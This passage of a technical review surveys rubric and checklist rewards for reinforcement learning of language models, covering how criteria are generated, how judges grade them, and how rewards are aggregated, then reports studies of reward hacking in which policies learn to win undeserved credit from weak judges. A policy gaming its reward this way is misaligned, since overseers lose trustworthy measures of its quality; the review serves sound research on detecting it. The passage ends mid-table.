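The difference between the physicians and the model with a reference is probably noise, since the paper reports 37.2 elsewhere for what looks like nearly the same recipe as the one that scored 35.9. Having a reference seems to matter more. Without one, none of the six models tested as criteria writers, from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen to GPT-4o, produced a score above 34.2. But clinicians had approved the reference answers, so this method still needs experts to supply answers, though not to write the criteria.

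Rezaei and colleagues also found that, on seven of nine measures, human rubrics beat those that o3-mini wrote without a reference. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the policy's win rate was 46.4% with human rubrics and 39.5% with generated ones. After AlpacaEval's correction for response length, the rates were 28.0% and 28.2%, so longer responses may explain most of the advantage on that benchmark.

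### Large automated collections

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) generated about 110,000 rubrics for medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. They wanted criteria that could still separate good responses from excellent ones.

The method has three stages. First, a model writes criteria based on a sample response, which keeps them close to what a real answer contains. It follows principles such as avoiding overlapping and compound items. Next, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, write rubrics for the same question, and a model merges them. Finally, a model analyzes two high-scoring responses and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. For a programming task, it might replace a question about whether the code is correct with one about whether it handles edge cases efficiently.

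Li and colleagues added these stages one at a time and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the resulting rubrics. LLMEval-Med is a second medical benchmark.

| How the rubrics were written | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With principles and a sample response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With merging across models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

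Each stage helps a little, but the gain over older rubrics is much larger. Generating new criteria for the same medical questions used in *Rubrics as Rewards* raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1. Criteria that GPT-5.1 wrote from a single prompt had already reached 60.9, though on a different set of questions, so much of the gain may come from using a stronger model to write the criteria.

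The finished medical and writing rubrics average over 30 criteria, although the principles recommend no more than 25. This gives the judge much more to grade for every response. The last stage identifies what is exceptional from the responses of existing models, so it can't add expert knowledge that none of those models has.

Li and colleagues found that adding negative criteria, which impose penalties, lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to judges grading such criteria less accurately.

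### Checklists from the instruction

Many requests need little outside knowledge because the user already states what they want in the instruction. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, turn such instructions into checklists of yes-or-no questions. A response is acceptable only if every answer is yes. They call this method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF).

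The simplest way to get a checklist is to ask a language model to extract one from the instruction. Viswanathan and colleagues call this the direct method. It tends to repeat the instruction in pieces, so they developed a second method that starts from actual responses:

1. Four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, respond to the instruction. Because the models differ in ability, so do the responses.
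2. A 72-billion-parameter model reads the instruction and the responses, and writes a checklist of all the ways a response could fail.
3. The same model gives each item an importance from 0 to 100.
4. The researchers add one universal item with an importance of 100. It asks whether the response addresses the request without irrelevant material and suits the context.

They added the universal item because early policies sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The item is compound, which goes against their own guidelines.

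Viswanathan and colleagues generated checklists for 130,000 instructions taken from real conversations with chatbots. For the request to make a sentence with the word "dense", the checklist has two items. One is whether the word appears (importance 100), and the other is whether the sentence is coherent and grammatical (importance 75).

The researchers compared the two methods by judging checklists for 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and by having GPT-4o judge checklists for 500 instructions. All figures in the table are percentages.

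| Quality | Direct, researchers | From responses, researchers | Direct, GPT-4o | From responses, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows naturally from the instruction | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| One requirement per item | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Chosen as the better checklist | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |

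The researchers and GPT-4o both favoured the checklists based on responses, but for different reasons. The researchers rated these checklists more comprehensive than the direct ones, while GPT-4o rated them less comprehensive. The researchers also identified many compound items in the direct checklists, where GPT-4o identified almost none. The two samples differ, but the 30-point gap suggests that GPT-4o overlooks compound items, which would make it a poor filter for them.

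The response-based method also gave better results in training. On FollowBench, the share of prompts on which the policy met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with direct checklists and to 75.3% with response-based ones. On IFEval, a test of mostly formatting instructions, the direct method slightly lowered the average score, while the response-based method raised it by 1.3 points. The two methods did equally well on a third benchmark, InFoBench.

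Checklists work less well when the user wants to learn something, because a checklist generated from the instruction doesn't include facts the instruction lacks. One user asked how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. The checklist covers whether the text explains this, flows logically, describes several effects, stays relevant and is concise, so a fluent but false explanation could pass every item.

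Zhao and colleagues also found that generating criteria in several steps works better than using a single prompt. For each writing task, their model first proposes 15 to 20 qualities, then merges them into 5 to 8, and finally describes what each score would look like. Policies trained with these rubrics scored 0.097 higher on WritingBench, on a scale from 0 to 1, than policies trained with rubrics generated from a single prompt. The policy also receives the rubric before it writes, both in training and in the test, so the gain may come partly from better instructions and not only from a better reward.

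### Criteria that change during training

A policy can develop habits during training that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric, so Rezaei and colleagues keep adding criteria as training proceeds. For each prompt, they pair eight responses from the current policy with eight from a comparison model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the responses in each pair and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with positive weights. A further pass merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. The judge then grades the responses on both the new and the human-written criteria, and the policy is updated.

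They give a mathematical argument for this. Suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. Then the error in the update has an upper limit:

size of the error ≤ constant × total weight of the missing criteria

The constant depends on how strongly the policy's output responds to changes in its parameters. Finding missing criteria lowers the limit. But the argument assumes that the criteria already in the rubric are correct, so it does not cover the effect of adding a false one.

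One of the paper's examples shows how this could happen. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. Rezaei and colleagues say the rubric overlooks a useful addition, the statement that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that statement would reward an error. The prompt for o3-mini makes such errors harder to catch because it restricts the model to taking new criteria from the responses, not from its own knowledge.

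The new criteria can also be poorly written. The human rubric for one chemistry problem has 20 criteria, most of them short, such as one that requires only the right final product. A single added criterion requires a plausible pathway, established principles, a justification for every step and a distinction between proven and speculative reactions.

Even so, they improved training. The table compares policies trained from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Arena-Hard is another benchmark of general requests, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

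| Criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus fixed universal criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, against the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| Plus criteria from pairs, against the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

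The largest gain over fixed human rubrics is 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, but correcting for length reduces it to between 2 and 4 points. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is at most 1.9 points, or about four of its 198 questions. Pairs clearly work better than single responses, perhaps because a comparison highlights how a better response differs from a worse one.

Shao and colleagues use changing criteria to train DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes research reports. Writing these criteria requires current information as well as good judgment, so before training, GPT-4.1 receives search results for each question and writes an initial set that stays in place throughout. In this set, 56% of the criteria are assertive, compared with 22% of those written without search results.

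At every training step, GPT-4.1 also reads the policy's new reports and the sources it retrieved. GPT-4.1 then adds positive criteria for new strengths and negative ones for undesirable behaviors. When some reports in a small experiment contained irrelevant Python code, GPT-4.1 added a criterion penalizing it, and the code became less common.

The list would soon become too long to grade, so the trainer prunes these added criteria after each step. It drops any on which all the reports scored the same and keeps those whose scores vary most. If a share p of the reports meets a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation of the scores is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when half of them meet it. This pruning keeps criteria that can influence the update, but not necessarily the most important ones. A criterion about bullet points that half the reports meet would rank above a safety criterion that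 90% meet, because their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3.

Criteria that changed during training raised the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points over fixed search-based criteria, and the gap grew over time. In a separate comparison of fixed criteria, the average over four benchmarks after 500 steps was 56.7 with search-based criteria and 55.6 with criteria written from memory, up from 54.7 before training. Nearly all of the improvement over the starting model came from one test of scientific literature reviews.

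The model that writes the criteria doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. Shao and colleagues built DR Tulu from Qwen3-8B. When they also used Qwen3-8B to replace the GPT models that wrote the criteria and judged the reports, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Having search results and comparing several reports may make up for using a weaker model to write the criteria.

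### Agreement with expert rubrics

Most of these studies compare generated and expert rubrics by training on them, which doesn't show how many of the experts' criteria a model would generate. *RubricRAG* (2026) examines this more directly by comparing generated rubrics with the physicians' lists in HealthBench, on 300 random questions and all of its "hard" subset. It also tests the human rubrics themselves and finds that criteria written for a specific question identify the better response more accurately than broader ones.

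Matching an expert's list is a demanding standard, since two physicians could reasonably choose different criteria for the same question. The results of Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a rubric can be useful without matching. For training, it matters more that the rubric ranks responses as an expert would.

Bansal and colleagues check this before training. They compare the rubric's scores with the experts' grades and confirm that good rewrites score above weak ones, such as exact copies of the question. They held the grades back for this check, but the rewrites come from the same sample of about 100 that supplied the explanations the rubric is based on. The check can catch a badly written rubric, but it measures only how reliable the rubric is, not how easily a model could exploit it.

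## Grading responses and turning the grades into a reward

Once a prompt has a rubric, a second language model, called the training judge, applies it to every response the policy samples. GRPO and similar algorithms need one reward per response, so the trainer combines the judge's verdicts into a single number.

### From verdicts to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical procedure:

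1. The judge reads the prompt, one response and the whole list of criteria in a single call.
2. For each criterion, it writes a short explanation and then "true" or "false".
3. A program combines the verdicts according to the weights.

Under the judge's instructions, a compound criterion counts as met only if the response meets every part, but where the criterion lists examples after "such as", one is enough. If a criterion describes a fault, "true" means the response has that fault. The judge grades all the criteria in a single call. Grading each one in a separate call changed agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

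The reward is the share of the available points that the response earns:

reward = (weights of desired criteria met + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights

The formula leaves out the minus sign on a fault's weight. For the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee, a hypothetical response says to avoid ibuprofen, take naproxen instead, watch for black stools and ask a pharmacist if the pain continues. Naproxen belongs to the same class of drugs and also raises the risk of bleeding, so the rubric penalises recommending it.

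| Criterion | Weight | True of the response? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Suggests paracetamol as an alternative | 3 | No | 0 |
| Names a sign of internal bleeding | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| Recommends another anti-inflammatory drug | −4 | Yes | 0 |

The response earns 8 of 15 points, a reward of 0.53. Mistakes by the judge can raise this considerably:

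| Judge's verdicts | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 8 | 0.53 |
| Wrongly credits the paracetamol criterion | 11 | 0.73 |
| Overlooks the fault | 12 | 0.80 |
| Makes both mistakes | 15 | 1.00 |

A judge could make both mistakes at once by accepting naproxen as a suitable alternative. Suppose the same group contains a safe response that meets every criterion except the one about signs of bleeding, which earns it 13 points, or 0.87. The safe response still scores higher than the dangerous one if the judge makes only one of the mistakes, but it scores lower if the judge makes both.

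Another common formula subtracts the weights of any faults, divides by the positive weights only and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It gives the naproxen response (8 − 4)/11 = 0.36. The score is lower, but within one prompt the two formulas differ only by a constant and a scale factor, which GRPO's normalisation removes. They produce different advantages only when a response's faults outweigh its merits. The subtracting formula gives every such response 0, so the policy can't learn which is less bad.

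Gunjal and colleagues word their pitfall criteria positively, which has the same effect as the first formula. They use fixed weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

### Separate verdicts or one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues call this weighted sum explicit aggregation. They also tested implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10, which the trainer rescales to between 0 and 1. Implicit aggregation doesn't require anyone to choose numerical weights, and the judge can decide that recommending naproxen ruins otherwise good advice. But a rating of 7 doesn't show which criteria the response failed.

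In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, the single rating gave the best results overall. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for an agent trained to write research reports. After one pass through the data, the agent scored 42.8 on a benchmark when trained with separate scores and 38.6 when trained with a single rating, as graded by the model that had also served as the training judge. When a different model graded the same two policies, the order reversed, with 24.2 for separate scores and 30.5 for the single rating. Because the order depends on the grader, this comparison can't settle which method is better.

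A more specific weakness of a weighted sum is that points for easy criteria can make up for missing the one that matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with such a sum on medical rubrics. Its score rose on the kind of rubric it was trained on, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria that test whether the response gets the main decision right. The drop was smaller when the same criteria, word for word, were combined in other ways. Grouping the criteria and giving points only when a response met every criterion in a group recovered a third of the loss, and giving one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%.

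In the warfarin example, a trainer could group the advice against ibuprofen with the ban on other anti-inflammatory drugs, for a total of 9 points. The naproxen response would then lose the 5 points it got for rejecting ibuprofen, and its reward would fall from 0.53 to 0.20.

Grouping criteria weakens the learning signal. If criteria are met independently, improving on one raises the expected reward in proportion to the probability that the rest of its group is met. A policy that usually fails the rest therefore gains almost nothing from meeting one more criterion. Rubric writers split compound items to avoid this problem, so grouping makes most sense for requirements that are useless without each other.

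### Items that a program can check

Some criteria are better checked by a program than by a language model. For example, language models are unreliable at checking whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, but a short program can do it perfectly.

The checklist method RLCF, from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, combines scores from a judge model with results from checking programs. For each checklist item, the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, gives the response 25 scores from 0 to 100, and the trainer averages them. A model also writes a checking program for the item, but only if it is highly confident that code can verify the item exactly. The program's result counts as 0 or 100, and the trainer averages it with the judge's average. The reward is the mean over all items, weighted by importance.

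Averaging protects against programs that check too little. For a prompt asking for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", the program passed both a correct translation and a garbled string of Spanish, Chinese and stray symbols. The judge gave them 95.2 and 0 with the checklist, but gave both 100 without it.

The programs' contribution to training is less clear. On FollowBench, the policy met every constraint on 73.6% of prompts when trained with programs alone, 73.8% with the judge alone and 75.3% with both. Removing the programs improved results on formatting constraints, where programs should help most, and worsened them on content constraints. When Viswanathan and colleagues started from a base model with no instruction training, leaving the programs out gave better results on FollowBench and Arena-Hard.

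### Training with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubric rewards with two simpler uses of a judge. In one baseline, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10 after reading only the prompt and the response. In the other, it also read a reference answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 responses per prompt, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge throughout.

The best rubric reward improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by up to 7% compared with the direct rating. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 would count as 31%. The gains over ratings that used a reference answer were small but consistent.

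The comparison of rubric authors, which used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training, also included simpler methods and shows how much each ingredient adds:

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Direct rating | 23.9 |
| Rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Generated rubric, no reference | 32.0 |
| Generated rubric, with a reference | 35.9 |

Access to a reference answer accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between the direct rating and the best rubric, and turning the reference into criteria accounts for the other 4.2. The weakest rubric method leads the rating with a reference by only 0.3 points in this table, though Gunjal and colleagues write that even this method "significantly surpasses" that rating.

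The HealthBench results also have a built-in bias, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main test. The policy may have learned to write responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence that the policy improved, because that benchmark has an answer key.

Rubrics may help small judges most. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same policy with four different judges and report these scores on synthetic medical data:

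| Judge | Score with a rubric | Score with a direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9 | 25.3 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 26.2 | 25.4 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 25.0 | 24.9 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 26.7 | 22.0 |

The smallest judge gained 4.7 points from the rubric and ended with a higher score than two larger judges. But the 14-billion-parameter judge gained almost nothing, so the gain does not vary smoothly with judge size.

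A test that involved no training supports the same conclusion. The team took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had OpenAI's o3 write a subtly worse version of each. Judges of every size more often scored the approved answer higher when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most.

### Training with checklists

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO's group-based loop. They sampled two responses to each of 130,000 instructions, graded both, and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. DPO then made the better response in each remaining pair more probable relative to the worse one.

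For comparison, they used the same procedure with preferences from other sources, including the reward models Skywork and ArmoRM and the 72-billion-parameter judge with no checklist. The AlpacaEval figures include the benchmark's correction for response length.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
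| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only source that improved all five benchmarks, with gains of about 4 points on FollowBench, 6 on InFoBench and 3 on Arena-Hard. The same judge model without a checklist also gave 25 scores per response but made the policy worse on every benchmark, so the difference came from the checklist rather than the size of the judge.

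The reward models did better than checklists on general conversation. Skywork beat checklists on Arena-Hard, and on AlpacaEval by 4.4 points, but it lowered scores on IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a response follows specific constraints. This pattern is not surprising, because checklists written from the instruction target those constraints.

Both reward models also beat checklists on most of RewardBench, a test of how well a scorer predicts preferences between fixed responses. Skywork scored 93.0 on its safety questions, compared with 71.4 for checklists. A high score on this test evidently doesn't guarantee that a scorer will be better for training.

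These results also provide little evidence about how exploitable the judge is. The policy never sampled new responses during training, so it could not stumble on a flaw in the judge and then produce more responses that exploited it. Viswanathan and colleagues leave training with policy gradients to future work.

Grading used by far the most compute. It took about four days on eight H100 GPUs, while training took three hours. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading time by more than half and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

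### How accurate the judges are

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the errors of possible training judges before any training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and each judge graded the answers against rubrics from *RubricHub*. They compared each judge's grades with the majority vote of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

In the table, a false credit is a criterion that the judge accepted and the panel rejected, and a false refusal is the opposite. Figures are percentages of all verdicts. Each cell lists medicine first and science second.

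| Judge | Agreement | False credits | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6 / 93.0 | 4.4 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 / 92.1 | 4.8 / 5.5 | 3.2 / 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4 / 90.8 | 5.0 / 5.7 | 4.5 / 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4 / 84.8 | 7.7 / 13.0 | 2.9 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 / 75.8 | 10.3 / 19.8 | 6.8 / 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9 / 67.5 | 37.1 / 31.0 | 1.0 / 1.5 |

Agreement ranges from 62% to 93%, and the weaker judges err mostly by giving too much credit. On medical prompts, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly gave credit 37 times for every time it wrongly withheld it. The next section describes how policies exploit these errors.

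Even a good judge rarely grades a long rubric perfectly. If errors were independent, a judge that is right 92.1% of the time would get all five verdicts in the warfarin example right in 66% of cases. GPT-4o-mini, which is right 82.9% of the time, would do so in 39%. On a rubric with 30 criteria, about the average for the medical rubrics in *RubricHub*, the better judge would get every verdict right only 8% of the time.

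The panel is only a stand-in for human experts. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each subject, using macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B did equally well, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. GPT-4o-mini trailed GPT-OSS-120B by 4 to 6 points, compared with 9 to 16 when both were measured against the panel. The two tests used different responses, rubrics and measures, so the gaps are not strictly comparable. The panel's members also agreed with each other on 95 to 97% of verdicts, which may partly reflect shared errors.

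### Ties and uneven criteria

Accurate verdicts can still make a poor reward if the responses in a group get the same or similar rewards. A rubric with four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allows only five different rewards, so a group of eight responses must contain ties. *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents, tried a scale with a middle grade for partly satisfied criteria, but the score was still close to 1 in about half of all cases.

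One remedy is to use the judge's confidence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, score each criterion by the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge, these continuous scores ranked 75.3% of groups entirely correctly on a dataset with known labels. Yes-or-no verdicts from the same judge ranked only 31.4% entirely correctly, partly because of ties. On a second dataset, the figures were only 14.9% and 2.3%.

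*Judging the Judges* (2026) does something similar for overall ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. If a judge gives a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, the rating becomes 3.6. The method then combines the ratings of two judges, giving more weight to the more confident one.

Continuous scores create a new problem because they can give equally weighted criteria unequal influence on the reward. Suppose a judge's scores average 12 when a response contains a required word and −12 when it doesn't, but 3 when its tone is suitable and −1 when it isn't. The gap is 24 points for the word and 4 for the tone, so the word has six times as much influence.

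Rescaling every criterion to the same gap reduced the share of perfectly ranked groups from 75.3% to 70.3%, even though Fan and colleagues used the true labels to do it. Dividing by a small gap also magnifies the noise in that criterion. They had more success limiting extreme scores to a range they estimated from each group.

Programs can produce bunched scores too. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of text similarity, where a response with one mistake and a response with ten can both score above 0.9. Its method spreads out the scores within each group before combining them.

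### Comparing responses with each other

GRPO uses only the relative quality of the responses in a group, so a trainer can ask the judge to compare responses directly. *QUEST* first compared each report with one by a stronger teacher model, but the policy lost nearly every time, which made the reward useless. Responses from the same policy are more evenly matched.

Yang and colleagues' Tournament-GRPO scores eight responses to a prompt in a knockout tournament. The trainer shuffles them into four pairs, and the judge uses the rubric to pick a winner from each pair. Winners get a point and advance, so one tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons. The champion gets 3 points in total, the losing finalist 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each and the rest none. The trainer rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1.

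In a single tournament, the score of every response except the best depends on luck in the pairings. The second-best, for example, has a one in seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and scoring no points. Yang and colleagues therefore repeat the tournament with new pairings and add up the points. They also tried groups of four from which two responses advance.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent that searches the web and writes reports, and tested it on Deep Research Bench. The first two columns show scores from the training judge, and the last shows scores from a model that was not used in training. GDPO scores each criterion separately and normalises each criterion's scores within the group before adding them.

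| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs | After one epoch, other grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rating | 38.6 | 32.1 | 30.5 |
| Separate scores | 42.8 | 41.2 | 24.2 |
| GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 | 33.5 |
| Every pair compared | 46.3 | 50.6 | 35.5 |
| Two tournaments, in pairs | 51.0 | 53.0 | Not given |
| Four tournaments, in pairs | 46.3 | 55.0 | Not given |
| Two tournaments, in groups of four | 50.0 | 53.6 | 42.0 |
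| Four tournaments, in groups of four | 49.9 | 50.3 | 43.1 |

The best of the ten tournament designs reached 55.1 after two epochs, 4.4 points above GDPO. Picking the best of ten overstates the method's gain, especially as each result comes from a single training run. Four of the ten designs ended below both GDPO and the comparison of every pair, and running more tournaments didn't reliably help. The last column is stronger evidence, because all four tournament designs in that test beat every other reward under a grader the policy had never trained against.

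Comparing responses slows training, which took about 11 hours when the judge scored responses one at a time, 63 hours with two pairwise tournaments, and 89 hours when the judge compared every pair. The advantage of tournaments over independent scoring was much smaller on HealthBench-Professional, where the best tournament design scored 52.5 and the best independent scoring method scored 50.6.

Picking winners also discards information. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that verdicts on individual criteria imply a preference between two responses, but a preference doesn't show which criteria either response met. A tournament must also have a winner, so even if all eight reports are bad, the best one gets the full reward.

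Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, keep the criteria apart. The judge compares every pair of responses on each criterion and may declare a tie, which gives each response a win rate per criterion. The trainer adjusts the rubric's weights in favour of criteria that separate the responses clearly and don't duplicate others. It then constructs two imaginary responses, one with the group's best result on every criterion and one with the worst. The reward depends on the distance to each:

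reward = distance to worst / (distance to worst + distance to best)

Unlike a weighted average, this method takes into account how evenly a response does across the criteria. If two criteria have equal weight and their win rates are spread in the same way from 0 to 1, a response with win rates of 0.6 and 0.6 gets 0.60, while one with 1.0 and 0.2 gets only 0.56, although their averages are equal. For weak responses, the uneven one gets the higher reward, so win rates of 0.8 and 0.0 get more than 0.4 and 0.4.

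Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 2,560 prompts and averaged the results over four benchmarks of writing and general requests:

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls per group |
|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward, one criterion per call | 63.0 | 112 |
| MatrixReward, all criteria in one call | 62.2 | 28 |
| Weighted average of the same win rates | 59.8 | 112 |
| MatrixReward's formula applied to independent scores | 57.9 | Not given |
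| Tournament-GRPO | 57.8 | Not given |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with one independent rating per response | 56.1 | 8 |

Asking about all criteria in one call scores 0.8 points lower but saves three quarters of the judge's tokens, so it seems the better choice. Tournament-GRPO did worse here than a simple ranking from all pairwise comparisons, which reached 61.5, whereas Yang and colleagues had found the reverse on research reports.

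MatrixReward's lead over DAPO also varies by benchmark, from 17 points on AlpacaEval and 8 on Arena-Hard to 2 on WritingBench and less than 1 on WildBench. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both measure how often a response wins a comparison. The policy was trained to win such comparisons, and the judge used in training also picked the winners on these two benchmarks.

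## How policies exploit rubric and checklist rewards

In the warfarin example, the response that recommended naproxen scored 0.53 from a judge that graded it correctly and 1.00 from a judge that made two mistakes. If the judge keeps making those mistakes during training, the policy learns to write more responses like it. A better judge would prevent this, but even a perfect judge would not penalize a dangerous dose of paracetamol, because the rubric has no criterion about the dose.

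Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiments to distinguish these two failures. They had stronger models grade the same responses against the same rubrics to find undeserved credit, and compare responses without a rubric to find what the rubrics miss.

### Credit the response did not earn

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for five epochs on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from *RubricHub*, and the policy never saw them. Each subject had one run with a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, whose verdicts before training had been much closer to those of the panel of three frontier models. All other settings were the same. Every 25 steps, the policy answered 300 test prompts, and both the training judge and the panel graded the answers.

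A judge also makes mistakes about an untrained policy, so a simple count of mistakes doesn't show what training has taught. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge accepts at one checkpoint after rejecting them at the previous one. Their exploitation rate is the share of new credits that all three panel members reject, weighted by points:

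exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the training judge starts to accept criteria worth 40 points, and all three panel members reject criteria worth 18 of those points. The exploitation rate is then 18/40, or 45%. A criterion that even one panel member accepts doesn't count as a false credit.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
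|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stays between 15% and 21% | Stays between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit the policy had gained was false. The policy did improve at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 before training to 0.38 after 250 steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

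Because the exploitation rate is a share, it can rise when false credits become more common or when genuine improvements become rarer. HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, provides a separate measure of quality. With the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports 25%, but its listed scores give 19%). With the strong judge, the score reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still 31.6 at step 450.

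The rates for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may overstate its mistakes. It agrees with human experts about as well as the panel's members do, so the panel may sometimes be wrong when the two disagree. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they require a unanimous rejection. The rates are lower bounds only if unanimous rejections are nearly always right, but in their check against experts, unanimity was no more accurate than a single panel member.

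*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence with Qwen3 policies and a different evaluation judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. In its ordinary medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the evaluation judge's score on the hard subset of HealthBench peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the evaluation judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. The training judge almost never withheld credit that the evaluation judge would have given, so nearly all its errors raised the reward. Late in training, responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit.

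This is only a partial replication, because the two papers share an author, a rubric collection and a weak judge. But the decline also appeared in policies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A stricter evaluation judge alone could not have caused it, because constant strictness would lower the whole curve without making it turn down.

### Three kinds of judge error

To find out why the judges made mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits from their four main runs. GPT-5.4 read each criterion with the judges' explanations and wrote one sentence on why the training judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted the sentences into three kinds of error, each with two variants. The examples in this table are invented.

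| Kind of error | Variant | Share of cases | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial match to a compound criterion | One part is missing | 32.9% | Advises against ibuprofen and names a warning sign of bleeding | Advises against ibuprofen only |
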